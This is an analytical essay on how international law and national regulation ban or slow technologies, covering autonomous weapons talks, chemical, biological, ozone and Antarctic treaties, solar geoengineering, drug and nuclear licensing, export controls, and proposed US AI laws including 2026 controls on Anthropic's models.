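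Both authors acknowledge limits. Crootof does not say how much weight each of the original eight features should carry. Watts accepts that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than a weapon's traits, and that states may reject a ban on a weapon while accepting limits on its use. The lists also leave out weapons that states dropped without any treaty, such as the radiological weapons of the 1940s and 1950s. The lists give campaigners useful questions to ask before they start, but campaigners can't work out the odds of success from them.

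### The laser ban as a precedent for autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person chooses its targets.

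Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012. In 2015 they published *Precedent for Preemption*, which presented the laser protocol as a model because states had agreed to it before anyone used blinding lasers in war. The report accepted that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have changed it much. It concluded, in a passage that Crootof quotes, that the unique qualities of autonomous weapons "make a preemptive prohibition even more pressing".

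Crootof replied that these differences make the laser ban a poor precedent. Of the twelve factors, only the strength of the public campaign favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Several countries were already using such weapons, including missiles that choose their own targets after launch. These weapons could react faster than people and work where people would die, so armies had no easy substitute. The wounds they caused were not unusual either, since a bullet from a robot sentry does the same damage as one from a soldier.

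A ban on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. Reports conflicted over whether a South Korean sentry gun could fire without human approval, and an outside observer had no way to tell. Defining which weapons to ban would be just as hard. If the ban covered only machines that reason like people, states could sign it and keep everything they were building, but if it covered existing systems, the states that owned them would refuse to sign. Crootof therefore recommended regulating autonomous weapons instead of banning them, ideally through a general treaty to which states could add detailed protocols.

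The two sides were partly answering different questions. Human Rights Watch was explaining why a ban was needed, and Crootof why states were unlikely to agree to one. Both can be right, because a weapon that would transform war gives humanitarians more reason to seek a ban and armies more reason to keep the weapon. But a precedent is supposed to show that a ban is feasible, and Crootof had the better argument on feasibility.

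Political scientists who have compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons put more weight on strategy. Campaigners against lasers and landmines could point to a particular injury, blindness or a lost limb. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so it causes no typical injury that campaigners could photograph. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound futuristic, and the same impression had slowed the campaign against lasers. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had also relied heavily on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which may stop being true as machines improve.

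These scholars recommended appealing to human dignity instead, and creating a legal duty to keep weapons under human control rather than banning a category of weapon. Such a duty would avoid some of the trouble with definitions. It would not solve Crootof's problem of detection, because another country would still struggle to find out whether a person had really approved a strike.

### The UN talks in late 2026

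States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In September 2026, a group of government experts finished a report on what an agreement might contain. The report affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version leaves out design and development, so its restrictions would apply later in a weapon's life than campaigners wanted. It also omits earlier references to predictability and reliability.

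Human Rights Watch had changed its request by then. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it joined Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots in asking for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. This is closer to Crootof's recommendation than the complete ban Human Rights Watch requested in 2012 was.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons had wide support, but not from the states that mattered most. In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for them. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

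The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held its review conference in Geneva in November. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the proposal failed. Several meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

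CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the agreement a "significant achievement" and reports that the ICRC regrets a missed opportunity.

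The consensus rule made this outcome likely but does not fully explain it, because states adopted the laser protocol under the same treaty and the same custom of consensus. By the time they adopted that protocol, the United States had changed its mind. In 2026 the United States and Russia were both developing autonomous weapons and both opposed binding rules, which is roughly what one would expect from Crootof's factors on military value and state commitment. The conference president said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. That leaves room for the mixed result Watts described, in which states refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on its use.

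Delay makes a ban harder to achieve. Activists say that drones that choose and strike targets on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. In early 2026, the chair of the expert group warned in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that technology could advance faster than the talks and that frustrated countries might write a separate treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s after the CCW produced only partial limits. A separate treaty would avoid the consensus rule, but the states now building autonomous weapons would probably not join it.

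## How international law prohibits or phases out a technology

States that agree to give up a technology must decide in the treaty which activities to forbid, what exceptions to allow, how to catch members that cheat and how to treat countries that stay out. Gupta and colleagues compared how existing treaties on weapons, pollution and mining handle these issues, looking for rules that could be used in a ban on solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, which no country has yet done on a large scale.

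The comparison is a useful catalogue, but it doesn't measure which rules worked. Finding that out requires looking at the history of each treaty. *Emerging Anticipatory Governance of Solar Geoengineering* (Bruggink, 2024) mentions that Gupta also helped to start the campaign for a ban.

### The main drafting choices

Most of these treaties do not restrict legitimate research. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an exception, since it would forbid every nuclear test explosion, including peaceful ones. Other treaties allow research under supervision. Countries that hunt whales for science, for example, must issue permits and report them. Members of the London Protocol, which restricts dumping at sea, have agreed on criteria for judging experiments that add iron to the ocean to make plankton absorb carbon.

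Absolute bans are uncommon. One example is a protocol on conventional weapons that forbids any weapon whose main effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. More often, states build in flexibility. They may choose general wording and interpret it at later meetings, as they did with the phrase "severe effects" in a 1977 convention on using environmental modification as a weapon. They may put details in annexes, which are easier to change than the main text. They may also regulate lawful activities close to the forbidden one so that nobody can use them as cover, which is why nuclear inspectors check civilian fuel.

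Six treaties show how widely the choices differ:

| Treaty | What it forbids | What it allows | How members check | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making, storing or transferring the weapons | Germs and toxins for peaceful purposes | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Members may not supply them with weapons |
| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Hostile use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Peaceful use | Expert committee, or a complaint to the Security Council | The ban protects only members |
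| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making and consuming listed chemicals, in stages | Essential uses | Annual national reports | Members may not trade the chemicals with them |
| Antarctic environmental protocol, 1991 | Mineral activity | Scientific research | Visits by other members | Members raise objections with them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, storing, transferring or using the weapons | Toxic chemicals for permitted purposes | Declarations and inspections | Members limit chemical trade with them |
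| Landmine convention, 1997 | Using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines | A few mines for training in clearance | Annual reports and fact-finding missions | Members urge them to join |

All six bind states, and most do not mention companies. A government that joins has to pass its own laws to control private firms.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many chemicals used as weapons also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, is now a raw material for plastics. A treaty that banned a list of chemicals would either severely damage the chemical industry or leave out some of the most dangerous chemicals. Chemists could also get around the list by inventing a new poison.

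The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. This definition covers substances that nobody has invented yet. It also covers chlorine used as a weapon, as when Syrian forces dropped it on towns, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists because waterworks everywhere need it.

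Inspectors cannot see what someone intends to do with a chemical, so the Convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals to monitor. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, including an ink ingredient that can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A chemical missing from the schedules can still be illegal if someone means to use it as a weapon.

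A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has thirty days to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declaration and watch the state destroy what it declared. Every year, members also report on civilian plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them.

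A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere on that country's territory, including at undeclared sites. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The inspected country can shield unrelated secrets, but it can't refuse the inspection. In almost thirty years, no member has demanded one. Governments may fear accusing another country and finding nothing, or revealing how they got their information.

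Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, and they must get assurances about final use before selling those countries Schedule 3 chemicals. This gave chemical companies a reason to want their own countries to join. American companies lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997, partly because they would otherwise have lost exports. The Convention now has 193 members.

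By July 2023, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The system is clearly better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had continued to carry out chemical attacks. In 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian officers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Members added the Novichok family to Schedule 1 the next year, though the purpose-based definition had already made it illegal as a weapon.

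Gupta and colleagues point out that research on new chemicals and medicines has flourished under the ban on chemical weapons. This suggests that a ban defined by purpose can leave most of a dual-use field free to develop.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines its weapons by purpose, but it has no schedules, required declarations or inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, which once included the Soviet Union, can veto action.

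In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but had no right to inspect it. In 1989 a senior scientist from the secret Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain, and in January 1991 British and American experts were allowed to visit four of its laboratories. They left convinced that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

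Negotiators then spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose honest companies' secrets. The argument has some merit, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs, destroy them before a visit and grow them again afterwards, whereas a stockpile of nerve gas is bulky and hard to get rid of. This partly explains why the two treaties differ. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the 1991 visit suggests that even limited access would have made the programme much harder to deny.

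The complaint procedure has done little since. In 2022, Russia became the first country to use it, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against it and ten abstained.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. States could not end the use of CFCs immediately because manufacturers already used these gases widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

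The first version of the Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, only required industrialised countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by 1998. In 1990 members decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries that used little had until 2010. The treaty limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore cannot meet its target by closing its factories and importing the same gas.

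After the deadline, members can approve exemptions for essential uses. A use qualifies only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and there is no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main exempted use. Companies had to apply through their governments, and the exemptions shrank as new inhalers reached the market.

Members stopped importing the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, so a country could not profit by staying out and taking over members' business. A non-member could avoid these trade bans by showing that it kept to the limits anyway.

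China and India held back from joining the Montreal Protocol until the other countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. When a country misses its targets, members have generally offered help before considering punishment. After Russia missed the 1996 deadline, donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

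The most unusual part of the treaty is the adjustment procedure. Members can speed up the schedule for phasing out a chemical that is already on the list, and the new schedule binds all of them without ratification. They try to reach consensus first. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

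Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Cheating has occurred, but atmospheric measurements can detect some of it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

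### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1988 governments finished a treaty that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under permits. Australia and France turned against it the following year, and it never took effect. A 1991 environmental protocol, which came into force in 1998, banned mineral activity instead.

Until 2048, members can change the ban only if all the consultative parties agree. These are the countries that have earned a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. From 2048 any of them can call a review conference, and lifting the ban would then take three steps:

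1. A majority of all members must adopt the change, including three quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991.
2. Three quarters of the consultative parties must ratify it, including every one of those 26.
3. Binding rules must be in force that settle whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

Any of the original 26 states can therefore block mining by failing to ratify. Other states can get around this only by using the withdrawal clause that the United States insisted on. As with whaling, the ban continues unless states agree to replace it.

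Nobody has shown that mining in Antarctica would be profitable, so the ban on it has not faced a serious test. A large rise in the price of some scarce metal before 2048 would provide one.

### How far substitutes explain success

Scholars usually attribute the ozone treaty's success to its trade rules, its fund and its capacity to tighten limits. Gupta and colleagues emphasise the capacity to tighten limits, because it let members respond to new science without renegotiating the whole treaty. They also present the OPCW as a model for checking compliance, but accept that any monitoring system depends on states being willing to hold each other to account.

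The availability of substitutes partly explains why companies stopped selling CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Spray cans could use other propellants well before the treaty was signed in 1987, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Substitutes for refrigeration were harder to develop. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped to produce the refrigeration substitutes that later made it easy to comply.

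Members of the Montreal Protocol relaxed its rules when substitutes were slow to arrive. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, by 2005, but American strawberry growers said they had no good alternative and kept getting exemptions for another decade. Some substitutes also caused harm. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to phase them down as well.

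The landmine convention is a harder test, because some armies doubt that they can do without mines. Campaigners and a group of mostly smaller states wrote it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Gupta and colleagues cite it as evidence that a ban can succeed despite opposition from powerful countries and can even influence how those countries behave. That was a fair reading for years, but the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty. The ban had no inspectors or trade penalties, and these countries left because they decided that they needed the weapon.

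Treaty design seems to matter most when giving up a technology is inconvenient but manageable. A fund can then bring in countries that would otherwise have waited, and a trade penalty can remove the advantage of staying out. Neither has much effect on a government that believes its survival is at stake.

### Solar geoengineering and the 2010 biodiversity decision

Solar geoengineering tests whether states can agree to ban a technology before anyone depends on it. In the most studied method, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Spraying might reduce the damage from warming, but it could also shift rainfall and harm the ozone layer, and temperatures would rise quickly if it stopped suddenly.

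Solar geoengineering is attracting public and private money. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, puts research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. One company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. Make Sunsets, a much smaller company, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons of sulphur dioxide, in quantities too small to affect the climate.

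No treaty covers solar geoengineering as a whole. States negotiated the environmental modification convention after American forces seeded clouds over Vietnam, and it forbids only hostile uses. A country that sprayed particles to cool the planet would call its purpose peaceful, and Gupta and colleagues note that this claim might be hard to judge in advance.

The closest thing to a global rule on geoengineering is a 2010 decision by the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, who include almost every country except the United States. Under the text, reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until it has an adequate scientific basis and governments have considered the risks. Small, controlled studies are exempt if they pass an environmental assessment. The passage resembles a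 moratorium in having a scope and termination conditions, but it opens by inviting governments to "consider the guidance below", "according to national circumstances and priorities".

The campaign group ETC Group argued in *The Geoengineering Moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity* (2010) that the decision amounted to a de facto moratorium. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, used the same phrase in *Das De Facto-Moratorium für Geoengineering unter der Biodiversitätskonvention* (2019). But Josh Horton, writing for SRM360, calls the label misleading because the decision only asked countries to consider a moratorium and none has adopted one.

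Horton's reading fits the words better, and it also fits what governments did next. When the Convention's secretariat asked members in 2013 and 2015 what measures they had taken, only five replied. The decision is soft law but has political weight. Members reaffirmed it in 2024, although Saudi Arabia blocked a paragraph from Pacific island states about the dangers of field experiments, as ETC Group (2024) recounts. In April 2026 the EU's governments called for a moratorium on deployment "in line with and reinforcing existing rules". The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026) includes the biodiversity decisions among those rules.

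Customary law may be stricter than the decision. It requires every state, including the United States, to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant environmental harm beyond its borders. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that this duty applies before any damage occurs. On the most demanding interpretation, states could not spray the stratosphere at all, because scientists can already foresee the harm from suddenly stopping. The International Court of Justice confirmed in July 2025 that the duty covers harm to the climate. But Sulyok acknowledges that no court has yet found a state in breach of the duty where no harm had occurred. In *Climate-related geoengineering* (2016), members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called customary law an "incomplete basis for global regulation".

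### A non-use agreement or more research

In 2022 a group of academics proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would not fund the technology's development, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or support it in international bodies. By 2024 more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organisations had backed the idea. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026) reports support from African ministers and a growing number of Pacific island states, but no group of countries has opened negotiations.

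Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone could govern the technology fairly, and they fear that the mere prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Church adds that small experiments cannot show the effects of spraying the whole planet for decades, so the only real test would be full deployment. Gupta and colleagues think a ban could still allow climate modelling and instead restrict the special high-altitude aircraft that spraying would probably need.

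Horton calls the proposal a ban in practice because it has no condition for ending. Some supporters would prefer something less final. Duncan McLaren, who signed the call, writes in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* that a moratorium would be wiser and that well-governed research might change his mind.

In 2023, the Climate Overshoot Commission, a panel of experienced political leaders, recommended a moratorium on solar geoengineering combined with more research. The moratorium would cover any activity that risks significant harm across borders, whether or not someone calls it an experiment. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering*, by an adviser to the panel's secretariat, defends this high threshold. The experiments scientists have proposed are thousands to billions of times too small to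 have a detectable effect on the climate beyond the site. One heavily criticized experiment would have released about a kilogram of material. Governments may one day face demands to use the technology in an emergency, and they will decide better if they have evidence.

The two sides disagree mainly about what research leads to, and less about its physical danger. Releasing a kilogram of particles harms nobody, but a funded programme creates scientists, companies and officials with an interest in continuing it. The five small outdoor experiments that the British government is funding could be the start of such a programme. The commission's answer was to schedule regular reviews at which a programme could end. Whether this works depends largely on whether governments would use the reviews to end programmes.

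Neither side has persuaded the UN to adopt its position on geoengineering. In 2019, the United States and Saudi Arabia stopped the UN Environment Assembly from studying how to govern it. In 2024, Switzerland withdrew a proposal to the Assembly on further research after African countries objected.

The tools of the ozone treaty would be of limited help. A trade penalty would do little to stop a country that can make its own particles and spray them from its own aircraft. Checking compliance would be easier in one respect, since satellites would detect spraying on a scale large enough to cool the planet, but they could not detect laboratory work. The obvious substitute, cutting emissions, is slow and expensive, so a country suffering from extreme heat might conclude that it had no substitute.

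### National and state bans

In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after Make Sunsets released balloons there without permission. The Canary's *Mexico to ban solar geoengineering in wake of unauthorised experiment* (2023) reports that officials gave few details about enforcement. Two years later, Horton found it unclear whether a legal ban had followed.

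Some American states have gone further. Tennessee banned the practice in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, most of which failed. Some of the support for these bills comes from believers in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft vapour trails contain chemicals the government is secretly spraying.

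Florida's law makes some weather modification a felony, with a fine of up to $100,000. Public airports must file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry the equipment, and residents can report suspected weather modification on a state website. Hester and Segall found no documented violations, because nobody had been doing what the law bans. Under the definition used here, a ban on something that no one in the state had reason to do is not restraint. The ban could become restraint if a company like Make Sunsets, which has launched balloons elsewhere in the United States, wanted to operate in Florida.

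Careless definitions have also extended bans to activities they were not meant to cover. Five states that have proposed or passed bans also run cloud-seeding programmes, which release particles into clouds to produce rain or reduce hail. A law against "weather modification" could criminalise the work of a state's own water agency. Some bills are broad enough to cover a student running a computer model.

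Hester and Segall would replace the bans with permits. Their model law would forbid large releases without a permit, allow small studies under supervision, and cease to apply if the federal government adopted rules at least as strict. They argue that a state with a blanket ban loses the power to demand monitoring and disclosure from the people it most needs to watch. This argument is stronger for experiments than for deployment, since a state could ban large releases and still require permits for small ones. No state can settle whether to deploy the technology, however, because particles released over Texas would spread beyond its borders.

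## Legal tools that slow a technology without banning it

Permits like those Hester and Segall propose for geoengineering are one of several legal tools that let a technology continue, but more slowly, in fewer places or at greater cost. How much these tools slow a technology depends largely on the burden of proof, which determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. Evidence about a new technology is usually inconclusive, so a rule that makes developers prove safety can hold back work that would go ahead if the government had to prove danger.

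### Approval before sale or operation

Congress gradually moved the burden of proof for medicines onto the companies that make them. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and no law had required its maker to test it. The next year Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the agency did nothing for sixty days, the company could start selling.

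In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Under the law at the time, an application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which stopped the application from taking effect. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, where the company never had permission to sell it, though it had given samples to more than a thousand doctors. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs work and to file their plans with the FDA before human trials. Far fewer new drugs reached the market over the following decade, though economists disagree about how much of the fall the law caused.

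A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant must persuade a regulator that the plant will be safe. For decades American companies needed one licence to build a plant and another to operate it, so they could spend billions before learning whether they could switch it on. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area around each plant. The county and the state refused to take part in one for Shoreham because they thought evacuation was impossible. The regulators considered the plant safe and granted it a full licence anyway in 1989, but local opposition had already led the owner to agree to hand it to the state for dismantling.

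American states have so far chosen disclosure and audits for frontier AI instead of approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains that California makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and that New York has similar rules. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, to check whether developers comply with its safeguards. Auditors can expose a careless company, but it doesn't need their permission to train or release a model.

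Congress is considering stronger rules in the FRONTIER Act, which would require an independent organisation to determine that a company's safety measures keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since outlined changes that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

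Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. The burden would be on the government, because it would have to act first. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Under that wording, a new and more capable model might not be covered until it had been on sale for some time.

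Only a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes close to drug law. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it would require federal approval before companies release any advanced model. It would also pause development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. Companies would need a federal charter and have to open their systems and facilities to regulators. The bill has little chance in the current Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

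### Secrecy and materials under the Atomic Energy Act

Sanders said the penalties in the bill follow laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than licensing by giving a civilian commission ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and of the plants that made it. The Act also created a category of information called restricted data, which covers how to make nuclear weapons and fissile material. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even a private scientist with no government ties. The government does not have to show that a particular fact is dangerous, and anyone who wants to publish it needs the government to release it first. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence but kept the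 secrecy rules.

Secrecy did not contain knowledge of the atomic bomb for long. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing weapons information with Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb, and Britain then built its own. Soviet spies had already obtained much of the American design. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory tested how much protection secrecy still gave by asking young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years.

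The physicists still had no plutonium, and making it takes a reactor and a chemical plant that are expensive and hard to hide. Controlling the material therefore probably did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons than controlling the ideas. In AI, the nearest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chip. The US government once owned all the plutonium in the country. It doesn't own the chips, but it restricts who may buy them abroad.

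### Two export controls that failed

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. The company has to persuade officials that the sale is safe, and courts rarely question a refusal based on national security. Governments have used them for centuries, usually to protect an economic or military lead.

In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of the skilled workers who could build it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) recounts that people still smuggled workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and on machinery exports in 1843.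 By then other countries had their own machine builders, and British builders wanted to sell to the same customers.

People evaded England's ban because the most valuable part of the technology was knowledge that one person could carry, and foreign employers would pay well for it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England did not meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. This may be too strong, because smuggling shows that people evaded the ban but not how fast the machines would have spread without it. Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered spinning mill in Derbyshire in 1771, almost twenty years before Slater's machines ran in Rhode Island. The ban may explain some of that gap, and the difficulty of building the machines without experienced mechanics the rest.

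American controls on encryption failed faster. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s officials readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers.

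Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and people copied it around the world over the internet. Supporters later printed its code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, and the export rules were causing American companies to lose sales. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The government removed most remaining limits on retail products in 2000, after pressure from industry and free-speech challenges.

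Export controls on encryption mostly affected people they weren't meant to restrict. A foreign government could easily get strong encryption, but ordinary customers often got the weak version because companies didn't want to maintain two versions. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### Chips

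Since 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips are harder to leak than software because nobody can copy them over the internet, but smugglers can still move them through third countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of both parties want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

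A foreign company can rent chips in another country and use them remotely. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department the power to regulate this, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power now.

Better software also weakens the controls over time. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer computations. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition has halved every nine to sixteen months. Chip controls can therefore delay a country's developers, but the delay shrinks unless the country also falls behind in software. The controls do not limit what American companies may train.

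### The 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter of 12 June. Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were versions of the same system; Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable had extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public.

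Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The letter did not explain the threat. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the weaknesses it exposed were minor and other public models could find them too. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns.

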